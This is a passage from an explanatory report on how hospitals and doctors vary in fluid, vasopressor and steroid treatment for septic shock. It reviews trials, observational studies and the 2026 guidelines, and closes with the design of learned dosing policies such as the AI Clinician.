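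An ICC of 0.14 implies large differences for an individual patient. Someone with a 69% chance of receiving a vasopressor at an average hospital would have a 35% to 90% chance across the middle 95% of hospitals. The researchers adjusted for age, severity scores, lactate, the type of intensive care unit and where in the hospital the shock began. They had no information on staffing, beds or other hospital characteristics, so they could not determine why hospitals differed.

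The timing of vasopressors varied widely among the Australasian patients. Keijzers and colleagues found that 30% started one within 24 hours of enrolment, a median of 4.7 hours after arrival. The middle half of those who started in the emergency department had received 1.5 to 3.0 L of fluid beforehand. Patients who started within 2.7 hours had received a median of 2 L, compared with 3.5 L for those who started after 7.7 hours.

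The early starters were also sicker. Their systolic pressure averaged 84 mm Hg, compared with 93 among the late starters, and their lactate was higher. Some late starters probably had a doctor who preferred to continue with fluid, while others got worse only later in the day, but start times alone don't show which patients were which.

### Which drug to add

The largest comparison of vasopressin use covers 584,421 patients with septic shock at 532 American hospitals between July 2008 and June 2013. About 17% received vasopressin during their stay. The median hospital gave it to 11.7% of these patients, and the range across hospitals was 0% to 69.7%. Patient characteristics accounted for more of the variation than the hospital did, with relative contributions of 0.56 and 0.37. These contributions were calculated by comparing how well different statistical models fit the data, so they are not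 intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs).

Practice has changed since then, so the old range is a poor guide to how often hospitals use vasopressin today. Guidelines at the time did not recommend vasopressin as a first or second drug, but it is now the usual addition to norepinephrine. Its use rose from 14.5% to 19.6% during those five years, and 21% of patients in the 34-hospital study received it in 2017–18, although many of them had other kinds of shock. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, still describes the drug's use in septic shock as highly variable.

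The share of patients who receive vasopressin is a crude measure, because two hospitals with the same share may start the drug at very different points. Bosch, Teja and colleagues (2021) measured the norepinephrine dose at which doctors added another drug. Of 4,401 patients with septic shock on norepinephrine, 1,357 next received a second vasopressor and 583 next received a corticosteroid, a hormone treatment that can help reverse shock. After adjustment for risk, hospitals added the second vasopressor at norepinephrine doses ranging from 6.4 to 92.6 micrograms a minute, or 0.08 to 1.16 µg/kg/min for an 80 kg patient.

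Hospitals accounted for 25.1% of the variation in this dose, after adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics. They differed even more in whether they tried a second vasopressor or a steroid first. The median odds ratio (MOR), which is the typical ratio between two hospitals' odds, was 3.28 for this choice. About 70% of patients who received either treatment had the vasopressor first. A patient with a 70% chance of getting the vasopressor first at an average hospital would have a chance of between 17% and 96% across the middle 95% of hospitals.

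More than half of the 4,401 patients received neither treatment, so the doses come from a selected group. The norepinephrine dose at which a second drug starts is an imperfect measure of the doctor's intended threshold. The average dose will be high at a hospital that adds a second drug only in desperate cases, but also at one where the pharmacy takes an hour to prepare vasopressin while the norepinephrine rate climbs.

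These patients also received care before the 2021 guidelines described norepinephrine doses of 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min as the usual range for adding vasopressin. Local rules still depart from that range. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock* (2026) describes one intensive care unit that adds vasopressin when norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min fails to maintain the target blood pressure. For an 80 kg patient, that is just over 8 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, compared with 20 to 40 under the guidelines.

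### A central line or a drip in the arm

Many hospitals now start vasopressors through a peripheral vein, usually in the arm, instead of a central line. Munroe, Heath and colleagues (2023), in *Use and Outcomes of Peripheral Vasopressors in Early Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, studied 594 patients at 29 Michigan hospitals between November 2020 and September 2022 who had started a vasopressor within six hours of arrival. Of these patients, 67.3% started it through a peripheral vein, and a third of that group never needed a central line.

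Whether vasopressors were started through a peripheral line depended much more on the hospital than on any recorded patient characteristic. Body mass index was the only patient characteristic independently linked to the route, and each extra unit was associated with about 2% lower odds of a peripheral start. The median odds ratio (MOR) between hospitals was 2.19. For a patient with a 67% chance of a peripheral start at an average hospital, this implies a range of 29% to 91% across the middle 95% of hospitals. The estimate is imprecise because there were only about 20 patients per hospital. At the lower end of its confidence interval, an MOR of 1.31, the range would be 54% to 78%.

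The table lists these estimates alongside those of Chen and colleagues and Bosch and colleagues. The sign ≈ marks values converted with the formulas in the previous section.

| Decision | Hospitals' share (ICC) | MOR |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid volume over 24 hours | 0.04 | – |
| Total vasopressor dose over 24 hours | 0.10 | – |
| Any vasopressor within 24 hours | 0.14 | ≈ 2.0 |
| Peripheral vein or central line | ≈ 0.17 | 2.19 |
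| Norepinephrine dose when adding a second vasopressor | 0.25 | – |
| Second vasopressor or steroid first | ≈ 0.32 | 3.28 |

The shares tend to be larger for decisions that a hospital can settle in advance, such as the route or the next drug, than for the volume of fluid, which doctors decide one bolus at a time. But the patients, years and statistical adjustments differ from row to row, so small gaps between the shares mean little.

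### Doctors within the same hospital

A comparison of hospitals can miss most of the variation between doctors. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, three doctors give similar patients an average of 2, 4 and 6 L of fluid. Both hospitals average 4 L, yet a patient's dose depends heavily on who is on duty. Corl found this kind of pattern for fluid. The low ICC in the 34-hospital study is compatible with the pattern but does not confirm it, because the remaining 96% of the variation includes differences between patients as well as between doctors.

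Attributing a treatment to one doctor is harder than attributing it to one hospital. Emergency doctors, intensive care doctors and trainees may all order fluid on the first day, but the record lists only one attending doctor. Doctors at the same hospital may also see different kinds of patients, for instance if one works mainly in the unit that takes the sickest.

*Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* (Soni, Minturn and colleagues, 2025) is about steroids rather than fluid or vasopressors, but its patients were already on a vasopressor. It separates differences between doctors from differences between intensive care units by using the electronic signatures on clinical notes to identify each patient's attending doctor on each day. The data cover 5,322 patients, 174 doctors and 26 units in one Pennsylvania health system between 2018 and mid-2020.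 Of these patients, 24.3% received a steroid within two days of starting a vasopressor.

Among the 115 doctors with at least ten patients, the share of patients given steroids ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%. Much of that range reflects chance, the unit and the patients. In the model, doctors varied far less, with a median odds ratio (MOR) of 1.35. At that MOR, a patient with a 24% chance of receiving steroids under an average doctor would have a chance of 15% to 37% across the middle 95% of doctors in the same unit. Variation between units was larger, with an MOR of 1.48.

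Soni and colleagues attribute 16.5% of the variation to units and 10.1% to doctors, but these percentages look too high. By the usual formula, their median odds ratios correspond to about 5% and 3%. The published percentages are close to the variances implied by those ratios, 0.17 and 0.10, so the researchers may not have divided by the total variance. On either calculation, the unit mattered somewhat more than the doctor, whereas Corl found that the doctor mattered more for fluid.

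The two findings could both be right, since a unit can have a shared rule about steroids while each doctor judges fluid separately. The Pennsylvania analysis also counted a doctor who worked in several units as a different person in each, which tends to understate how much doctors matter. Doctors who often prescribed steroids did not differ significantly from the others in sex, experience or specialty. They tended to prescribe them at lower vasopressor doses, consistent with a lower threshold for treatment, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

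Unrecorded differences between patients affect all of these estimates, but giving several doctors the same written case removes those differences. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski (2025) report how 83 clinicians at an American academic health system responded to two such cases. About half were attending physicians and half advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. They chose treatments from a list for each of seven days.

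The researchers sorted the answers into three styles. Thirty clinicians gave fluid and vasopressors early and added more treatments by the fifth day, 21 kept to fluid and antibiotics throughout, and 32 escalated quickly with many treatments. A substantial number recommended no fluid at the start, especially in the second case. Since all the clinicians had the same information, differences between patients cannot explain the disagreement.

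The three styles are less certain, because the method used, k-means clustering, divides answers into a set number of groups even when they lie on a continuum. On psychological tests, clinicians in the three groups did not differ significantly in tolerance of ambiguity, appetite for risk or optimism, though the rapid escalators scored slightly higher on rational decision-making. Fewer of the rapid escalators were physicians (28%, compared with about 60% in each of the other groups), and they spent more of their time in intensive care. Training and setting are therefore plausible causes of the differences in style, but the groups are too small to separate their effects.

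The article appeared in 2025, but the clinicians completed the questionnaire in 2017–18. The team sent 1,078 invitations and analysed 83 sets of answers, and clinicians who complete a long questionnaire may not be typical. A written case also lacks the colleagues, alarms and changing blood pressure that influence real decisions. The experiment shows that clinicians can disagree about the same patient, but it did not measure how much their fluid and vasopressor doses would differ at the bedside.

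### Hospital rules and intensive care beds

Hospital rules can change when a patient receives a vasopressor and which one. In the Michigan study of peripheral vasopressors, patients who started through a peripheral vein did so a median of 2.5 hours after arrival, compared with 2.7 hours for those who started through a central line. The true delay could be longer than this 12-minute difference, because the study excluded anyone who started more than six hours after arrival, including any patients delayed that long by a central-line rule.

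The choice of drug also varied with the route. Munroe and colleagues found that 84% of patients who started a vasopressor through a peripheral vein initially received norepinephrine, compared with 97% of those who started through a central line. Some hospitals may allow only certain drugs through a peripheral vein, or stock a different one in the emergency department. In Australia and New Zealand, 42% of patients on a vasopressor received metaraminol, which American hospitals rarely use. Comparing norepinephrine use alone would make these patients appear undertreated.

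Most hospitals now permit some use of vasopressors through a peripheral IV line. In IVTeam's *Peripheral vasopressor infusion survey*, pharmacists at 86% of 132 institutions in five countries reported that their institution gives norepinephrine this way. The survey also covered limits on duration, rate and concentration. These matter as much as permission, because a hospital that allows peripheral infusion for only a few hours, or only at a low rate, will still need to place a central line in many patients.

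A patient on a vasopressor usually needs an intensive care bed. In the Australasian study, 88% of patients who received a vasopressor entered intensive care within 24 hours, compared with 37% of all patients. A doctor with no free bed may therefore keep giving fluid, hoping to avoid an infusion that the ward cannot manage. Admon and colleagues found that American hospitals differ widely in how readily they admit similar patients to intensive care. None of the studies of fluid or vasopressors described here recorded whether a bed was free when doctors chose the treatment, so it is unknown how much bed availability affects doses.

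Treatment also varies with when and where patients are admitted. After adjustment, Australian intensive care patients on either metaraminol or norepinephrine had 55% higher odds of receiving metaraminol if they were admitted outside normal hours, and 47% higher odds if they were in a regional unit. This may be because fewer staff who can place a central line are available at night and in smaller hospitals. In their 2023 analysis of the 977 patients with sepsis in the American shock data, Chen and colleagues found that patients whose blood pressure first fell in the emergency department were more likely to receive the recommended three-hour treatment. Emergency departments have routines for sepsis, but on a ward a doctor may not notice right away that a patient is deteriorating.

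### Monitoring

Hospitals also differ in how they check whether a patient needs more fluid. Among the 34 hospitals, the ICC was 0.25 for using any physiologic assessment, such as heart ultrasound, the leg-raising test or pressure measurements from a catheter. Only 39% of patients had a recorded assessment within 24 hours, usually an ultrasound, though others may have had one that wasn't documented.

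Chen and colleagues found that, after adjustment, patients who had these checks received about 4% more fluid on average than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 7% less to 16% more. This small difference does not rule out that the checks guided treatment, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If half the checks led doctors to give another litre and the other half led them to withhold one, patients would have benefited from more individual treatment without any change in the mean.

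Patients with an assessment had about twice the odds of receiving a vasopressor, and their total dose was 45% higher. A doctor who sees a full heart on a scan may start norepinephrine instead of giving another bolus. Alternatively, doctors may be more likely to scan with ultrasound when a patient is already on norepinephrine and getting worse. The analysis counted assessments and drugs over the same 24 hours, so it does not establish which came first. The assessed patients were also sicker, and severity scores may not have captured the whole difference.

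Even if assessments cause doctors to use vasopressors, they would explain little of the difference between hospitals. If 65% of patients without an assessment receive a vasopressor, and an assessment doubles the odds, about 79% of assessed patients would receive one. A hospital that assesses 20% of its patients would then give a vasopressor to about 68% of them, and one that assesses 60% would give it to about 73%. That gap of 5 percentage points is much smaller than the range of 35% to 90% implied by the hospitals' ICC for vasopressor use.

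## Which differences in treatment change what happens to patients

Randomised trials are the best way to test whether one treatment leads to better results than another, because they assign patients to treatments by chance. Several large trials have compared smaller with larger volumes of fluid in sepsis and found similar death rates, but studies of hospital records often link volume to survival.

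### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which took place at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. The trial randomised 1,000 adults whose blood pressure was still low after 1 to 2 L of fluid and whose lactate was above 2 mmol/L. In the vasopressor group, staff stopped resuscitation fluid, started a vasopressor at once, and gave 250 mL fluid boluses only for specific signs such as a rising lactate. In the fluids group, they gave up to 1 L in the next hour and 500 mL boluses after that, and started a vasopressor when further fluid no longer seemed useful. The assigned treatment lasted 6 to 24 hours.

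Over 24 hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 1,140 mL of fluid and the fluids group 2,248 mL. Vasopressor use differed less. In the vasopressor group, 86.5% of patients received a vasopressor, starting a median of 24 minutes after randomisation, compared with 67.6% and 84 minutes in the fluids group.

Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). The median is a poor guide to deaths because a few extra deaths would barely change it. By day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died, a relative risk of 1.14 (0.85 to 1.54). If the true death rate with more fluid is 14.4%, that interval is consistent with a rate of 12% to 22% with less fluid.

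Staff reported pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, in 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. They knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have looked harder for oedema in patients given more fluid, as Peake and colleagues acknowledge. About 15% of each group needed a ventilator, so any extra oedema did not visibly increase severe breathing failure. Early vasopressors also led to more intensive care admissions, with 76.5% of the vasopressor group admitted and 67.8% of the fluids group.

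CLOVERS, an American trial, produced a wider gap in fluid between its groups. It enrolled 1,563 patients at 60 centres after they had received 1 to 3 L of initial fluid (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023, *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*). By 24 hours after randomisation, the restrictive group had received a median of 3.3 L and the liberal group 5.4 L, including the initial fluid. In the restrictive group, 14.0% died before going home by day 90, compared with 14.9% in the liberal group (difference −0.9 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4.4 to 2.6). The trial stopped before reaching its planned 2,320 patients because it had little chance of showing a benefit.

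The European trial CLASSIC tested fluid restriction later, in patients who were already in intensive care and had received their initial fluid. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) reports that, among 1,554 patients, 42.3% of those on restricted fluid and 42.1% of those on standard care died within 90 days.

These results rule out a large average effect of restricting fluid but not a modest one. ARISE FLUIDS and CLOVERS both counted deaths from any cause by day 90. In CLOVERS, 22.4% of patients given less fluid died, compared with 21.9% of those given more. Pooling the differences from the two trials, weighted by their precision, gives about 1 extra death per 100 patients with less fluid (95% confidence interval, 2 fewer to 4 more). Trials of this size would usually miss a true difference of 2 deaths per 100 patients.

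### When to start the vasopressor

ARISE FLUIDS and CLOVERS changed the volume of fluid and the timing of vasopressors together, so neither shows the effect of timing alone. If early vasopressors helped slightly and less fluid hurt slightly, the two effects could cancel out.

A smaller trial in Thailand, CENSER, tested early vasopressor treatment more directly. Its 310 patients received either a low, fixed dose of norepinephrine (0.05 µg/kg/min) from the start or usual care. After six hours, 76.1% of the norepinephrine group had reached the target blood pressure with signs of better blood flow, compared with 48.4% of the usual-care group. By day 28, 15.5% of the norepinephrine group and 21.9% of the usual-care group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). CENSER also took place at a single hospital, as did the 2001 trial of early goal-directed therapy, whose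 result larger trials did not reproduce.

The British trial EVIS may provide a better test. Its protocol, Greater Glasgow and Clyde Health Board's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis* (2024), sets a target of 1,005 participants. One group starts norepinephrine through a peripheral vein and gets fluid boluses only as rescue treatment, while the other gets usual care, about 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours. Treatment follows the assigned plan for 48 hours, twice the maximum in ARISE FLUIDS, and the main outcome is again days alive and out of hospital at day 90. EVIS was still recruiting in June 2026, according to *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (St Emlyn's, 2026), a commentary that includes the views of the EVIS chief investigator.

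### Treatment guided by the patient's response

Other trials tested a method for deciding on each bolus, without fixing the volume in advance. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, published in 2019, compared treatment guided by capillary refill time with treatment guided by lactate in 424 patients. Araghi reports that 34.9% of the capillary refill group and 43.4% of the lactate group died within 28 days (P = 0.06), and that the capillary refill group received less fluid.

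Its successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025), compared a personalised protocol aimed at normal capillary refill with usual care in early septic shock. McMullan and Silversides (2026) report in *Fluids in sepsis* that patients on the protocol received less resuscitation fluid and did better on the main outcome, a hierarchical composite that ranks death first, then time on life support, then time in hospital. Two patients who both survive can still differ on the second or third item, so the protocol could do better on this outcome by shortening life support without preventing any deaths.

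*Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock* (Nagy, Hollósi and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials in which clinicians tested the patient's response, for example by raising the legs, to decide whether to give more fluid. Across eight trials with 901 patients, the odds of death within about a month were 38% lower with this guided treatment than with fixed volumes or other unguided care (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If 30% of patients died with unguided care, about 21% would die with guided treatment.

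It would be surprising if choosing boluses better had such a large effect, because the volume itself mattered so little in much bigger trials. Most of the eight trials were small and each took place at a single hospital, and leaving out any one of three trials makes the result statistically non-significant. In FRESH, an American and British trial of 124 patients, 5.1% of the guided group needed dialysis, compared with 17.5% under usual care. When Nagy and colleagues pooled FRESH with three other trials, the difference in dialysis was no longer clear.

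### What hospital records suggest

Records from ordinary care, however, show differences in mortality. Corl, whose study of 612 American hospitals showed how widely first-day fluid volumes vary, found lower mortality among patients who received moderate volumes.

*Comorbidities, Weight-Based Initial Fluid Resuscitation, and Mortality in Patients With Sepsis* (Munroe, Walzl and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. It compared patients at 67 Michigan hospitals who received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within six hours of arrival with those who received less. The study analysed 25,481 patients in four groups, adjusting for patient characteristics. In the table, hypoperfusion means low blood pressure or a lactate above 4 mmol/L, and severe comorbidity means a markedly weakened heart, a badly narrowed aortic valve or end-stage kidney disease. The table omits the smallest group, 823 patients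 with a lactate of 2 to 4 mmol/L and a severe comorbidity.

| Patients | 30-day deaths, 30 mL/kg or more | 30-day deaths, less | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoperfusion, no severe comorbidity | 26.0% | 30.4% | −4.4 (−6.1 to −2.7) |
| Lactate 2–4, no severe comorbidity | 12.0% | 13.9% | −1.8 (−3.6 to −0.1) |
| Hypoperfusion with severe comorbidity | 34.7% | 38.8% | −4.1 (−9.0 to 0.8) |

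Doctors often hold back fluid from patients like those in the third row. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that the full dose benefits these patients, but it does not suggest that the full dose harms them on average. A review of 37 observational studies, summarised by Shannon Markus, similarly found no significant difference between conservative and liberal fluid in patients with heart failure, chronic kidney disease or cirrhosis.

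Ward, Kuttab and Badgett reviewed 30 studies of fluid given in roughly the first eight hours in *The Effect of Early Fluid Resuscitation on Mortality in Sepsis* (2025). Patients given less than 20 mL/kg had a higher risk of death in 11 of 13 studies. Those given more than 45 mL/kg had a higher risk in 6 of 11, about what chance would produce. The three randomised trials in the review compared volumes from about 30 to 72 mL/kg and showed no difference in mortality (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.24). Ward and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for harm as low for volumes below 20 mL/kg and very low for those above 45 mL/kg.

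Much higher volumes may harm the sickest patients. In *Variability in usual care fluid resuscitation and risk-adjusted outcomes*, ventilated patients in shock died more often than predicted once their first-day fluid reached 7 L (40.9% versus a predicted 37.2%).

### Why records and trials can disagree

One explanation is confounding, in which something the analysis fails to account for affects both the treatment and the outcome. In sepsis, confounding often makes treatment look harmful because doctors give more to sicker patients. Chen and colleagues analysed the first three hours of care at 34 centres. Their figures imply that about 35% of patients who received the recommended treatment died, compared with about 25% of those who did not receive it. Treatment and death were no longer associated after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals. An analyst with less information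 about severity might have concluded that the recommended treatment increases deaths.

Confounding can also make fluid look beneficial. Doctors may give less fluid to a frail patient who has chosen comfort over aggressive treatment, and such patients often die. A team that gives the full volume promptly may also give antibiotics promptly. Early deaths can add to the bias, because patients who die early have less time to receive the full volume.

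A single hidden factor would have to be strong to explain the whole 4.4-point difference in Michigan. For example, if it affected 15% of the patients given less fluid and 5% of the others, it would have to raise the risk of death by 44 percentage points. Several weaker factors could together explain the difference, so the result is credible but not conclusive evidence for the full dose.

The other explanation is that trials and observational studies compare different volumes. Patients in ARISE FLUIDS had already received a median of 18 mL/kg before randomisation. Adding the medians for the next 24 hours gives roughly 32 mL/kg in the vasopressor group and 47 mL/kg in the fluids group. Even the vasopressor group, whose fluids were restricted, typically received about the recommended initial dose, although over a longer period. Low-volume patients in observational studies often received less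 than 20 mL/kg.

Ordinary practice also includes smaller and larger fluid volumes than those the trials compared. Average first-day volumes ranged from 1.7 to 7.4 L in Corl's study, while the medians in CLOVERS were 3.3 and 5.4 L. TheNNT's *Fluid Volumes in Adults with Sepsis*, a summary of 13 trials, gives average resuscitation volumes of 1.7 L in the lower-volume groups and about 2.8 L in the higher-volume groups. Finding no difference between those volumes provides little evidence about the effects of giving a patient 0.5 L or 8 L.

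Both kinds of evidence could therefore be right. The risk of death might fall as volume rises to 20 or 30 mL/kg, stay nearly flat over the range the trials compared, and rise again at very high volumes. No trial in a well-equipped hospital has tested the lowest of these volumes. Araghi notes that almost every patient in CLASSIC, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS had received substantial fluid before randomisation, so nobody knows whether giving very little fluid from the outset is safe.

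### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

The 2026 international sepsis guidelines grade each statement by strength and by certainty, which is how confident the panel is in the evidence. They use "recommend" for strong statements and "suggest" for weaker ones. The table lists the main statements on fluid, vasopressors and blood pressure from the Society of Critical Care Medicine.

| Decision | Guideline | Certainty |
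|---|---|---|
| Initial volume | Suggests at least 30 mL/kg in three hours | Low |
| Volume after 30 mL/kg, if blood flow is still poor | Suggests either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Low |
| How to judge the need for fluid | Suggests dynamic tests, such as raising the legs | Low |
| Balanced crystalloid or saline | Suggests balanced | Moderate |
| Starch solutions | Recommends against | High |
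| Fluid or vasopressor first | Suggests fluid, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Very low |
| Peripheral vein or central line | Suggests a peripheral start over waiting for a central line | Very low |
| First vasopressor | Recommends norepinephrine | High over dopamine, low over epinephrine |
| Initial MAP target | Recommends 65 mm Hg over higher targets | Moderate |
| Initial MAP target from age 65 | Suggests 60–65 mm Hg | Low |
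| Second vasopressor | Suggests vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are escalating | Moderate |
| Third vasopressor | Suggests epinephrine | Very low |

The statement on fluid after the first 30 mL/kg permits much of the variation between hospitals. Two patients with the same blood pressure and lactate could receive volumes that differ by 2 L, as the CLOVERS groups did, and both would be treated within the guideline. The panel advises doctors to consider conditions such as heart failure and whether a monitored bed is available, because a restrictive approach may require vasopressors. This advice therefore supports giving more fluid in hospitals with few intensive care beds.

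The guideline leaves room for judgement elsewhere too. It allows doctors to start fluid and a vasopressor together when a patient is in unstable shock, which they identify by signs such as mottled skin and confusion. It also allows blood pressure to be within 5 mm Hg of the 65 mm Hg target, because nobody can hold it at an exact figure.

### Does no average difference mean that variation is harmless?

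Peter Jones, who led the ARISE FLUIDS trial in New Zealand, says in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either the fluid or the vasopressor approach, depending on the patient and circumstances. That is a reasonable conclusion for patients like those in the trial and for volumes within the range it tested. The trial does not show that every volume used in practice is equally safe for every patient.

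The trials left out many patients for whom the choice might matter most. Peake and colleagues excluded people whose doctors judged the trial treatments unsuitable, then enrolled about half of the 2,080 patients who were eligible. CLOVERS excluded patients with fluid overload and those severely dehydrated for reasons other than sepsis, and it required the treating clinician to approve each patient's participation. Neither result shows that giving 4 L to a patient who already has fluid in the lungs is safe.

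Trials in Africa show that extra fluid can kill patients in some settings. In FEAST, a trial of more than 3,000 severely ill children, about 10.5% of those given boluses died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those given none. McMullan and Silversides attribute the extra deaths mainly to circulatory failure, not to fluid in the lungs. In a Zambian trial of 209 adults, a protocol that included more fluid, vasopressors and blood transfusions raised the death rate from 33.0% to 48.1%. Adults on the protocol received a median of 3.5 L by six hours, which is not unusual in an American hospital. The danger of a given volume may therefore depend on the patients and the care available.

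Two treatments can also have the same average result when each is better for some patients. Suppose that half of all patients have a 12% risk of death if treated mainly with fluid and 18% if treated mainly with vasopressors, while the other half have the reverse. A trial would find 15% mortality in both treatment groups, and choosing treatments at random would also produce 15%. Giving every patient the better treatment for them would produce 12%. If doctors already did this, a uniform rule would raise mortality from 12% to 15%.

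So far the trials have not identified groups of patients who respond differently. In ARISE FLUIDS, the treatment arms differed by less than 3 days alive and out of hospital in every subgroup defined by age, sex, lactate, severity, source of infection or earlier fluid. The largest difference that Shapiro and colleagues highlight was among patients on long-term dialysis, whose mortality was 20 percentage points lower with less fluid. That estimate comes from only 73 patients, and its confidence interval runs from 42 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Testing many subgroups also makes one striking result likely by chance. Groups defined by blood markers or by combinations of measurements could still respond differently.

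### When would narrowing variation save lives?

The opposite inference, that wide variation must be costing lives, can be tested with simple arithmetic. Let r(v) be the risk of death for a patient who receives volume v. If volumes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and patients are otherwise alike, then approximately:

average risk ≈ r(μ) + ½ r″(μ) σ²

The term r″ measures how sharply the risk curve bends. If risk falls in a straight line as volume rises, r″ is zero. Narrowing the spread around the same average then prevents no deaths overall, because the patients moved up from low volumes gain exactly as much in total as the patients moved down from high volumes lose.

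The Michigan data illustrate this if the full dose really does lower mortality by 4.4 percentage points. In earlier figures from the same registry, 59% of eligible patients received it, with a range of 24% to 82% across hospitals. Moving every hospital to 59% would eliminate the variation but prevent no deaths, whereas moving them all to 82% would prevent about 1 death per 100 eligible patients because it would raise the average.

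Narrowing the variation in fluid volume does help if risk is lowest at a middle volume. Suppose risk is lowest at 4 L and rises by half a percentage point times the square of the distance from 4 L in litres. A patient given 7 L would then have 4.5 points more risk than one given 4 L. If volumes vary around 4 L with a standard deviation of 1.45 L, roughly the spread implied by Corl's range, the variation would cause about 1 extra death per 100 patients. If risk is instead flat for a litre or two on either side of 4 L, as the trials suggest, most of the benefit would come from changing treatment at the extremes, and persuading a doctor who gives 3.5 L to give 4 L would achieve almost nothing.

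This calculation also assumes that 4 L is best for everyone. If one patient needs 2 L and another needs 6 L, giving both 4 L would remove the variation but treat both wrongly. Outcomes depend on how far each patient's dose is from the volume that is best for that patient, so we can't tell from the size of the spread how many deaths a more uniform policy would prevent.

### Decisions with and without a supported standard

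A common standard is easiest to justify where the evidence favours one option and few patients need another. Avoiding starch solutions and choosing norepinephrine over dopamine clearly meet both conditions. Starting with a MAP target of about 65 mm Hg also has reasonable support, although older patients may do as well with a slightly lower one.

Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor, but the guideline does not compare it with metaraminol, which was given to about a third of the ARISE FLUIDS patients whose drug was recorded. St Emlyn's argues that metaraminol mainly constricts arteries and lacks norepinephrine's effects on the veins and heart. This is a plausible reason to prefer norepinephrine, but it rests on physiology, and ARISE FLUIDS did not randomise patients between the two drugs.

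Balanced crystalloid is a good candidate for standardisation because the choice between it and saline depends little on the individual patient. In the American trial SMART, 26.3% of patients with sepsis died within 30 days on balanced fluid, compared with 31.2% on saline. Two later trials in general intensive care populations found much smaller differences in 90-day mortality. In Brazil, it was 26.4% on balanced fluid and 27.2% on saline, and in Australia and New Zealand it was 21.8% and 22.0%. The benefit may be small, but hospitals could obtain it by changing what they stock, except for patients with traumatic brain injury, for whom the guideline suggests saline.

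The evidence for a standard initial fluid volume is weaker. Observational studies suggest that less than 20 mL/kg is too little for most patients with low blood pressure, and no large trial contradicts this. That is a reason to check why a patient has received so little, but not to give everyone exactly 30 mL/kg, particularly as the European guideline treats that figure as an upper limit.

Safety matters more than a direct effect on survival when choosing the route for a vasopressor. Among 500 CLOVERS patients who received a vasopressor through a peripheral vein, Shapiro and colleagues found three possible leaks, all of which resolved without treatment. A hospital that bans peripheral infusions would need a good reason to make patients wait for a central line, although no trial here shows how many lives the shorter wait would save.

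There is no supported standard for how much fluid to give after the first 30 mL/kg, exactly when to switch to a vasopressor, or at what dose of norepinephrine to add vasopressin. Hospitals differ considerably on when to add vasopressin, and one rule learned from hospital records is meant to provide the missing standard. Learned policies could help most with these decisions, but their advice cannot be checked against an established right answer.

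## How a dosing policy is learned from hospital records

Most learned policies for fluid and vasopressor doses follow the design of the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a proof of concept, developed on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston intensive care database MIMIC-IV, and tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Later researchers have replaced most of its parts, but many still use its 4-hour time steps and its grid of 25 possible treatments.

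### Four-hour steps

A patient's record contains measurements and doses at irregular times, but the learning methods need them at regular intervals. The AI Clinician divides up to 72 hours of each stay, from a day before the onset of sepsis to two days after it, into 4-hour steps. For each step, it averages repeated measurements such as heart rate, adds up the fluid and takes the highest vasopressor dose.

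Steps this long can hide differences between doctors' decisions. The hypothetical man in the first section still had a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 60 mm Hg after ninety minutes and 2 L of fluid. Suppose one doctor starts norepinephrine at that point, while another gives a further litre of fluid and starts norepinephrine an hour later, and both reach 0.25 µg/kg/min by the fourth hour. Both treatments are recorded as the same action within one step, because the peak norepinephrine dose is the same and both fluid volumes fall in the AI Clinician's top category. A policy learned from such data cannot be used to determine which doctor's timing was better.

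In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that a 4-hour time step is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the need to capture sudden changes. The 4-hour step remained common, and ten of the 13 earlier studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used no other step size.

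Sun and Tang trained policies with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. The 1-hour and 2-hour policies gave the best and most stable results overall, but the estimated differences were small. Shorter steps also make a new policy's results harder to estimate from old records, because each stay contains more decisions and so more chances for the policy to depart from what the doctors did.

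### The patient's state

The policy bases its recommendation on a description of the patient, called the state. Komorowski and colleagues used 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. An algorithm grouped 4-hour steps with similar values into 750 clusters, and the policy treats every patient in a cluster as being in the same state.

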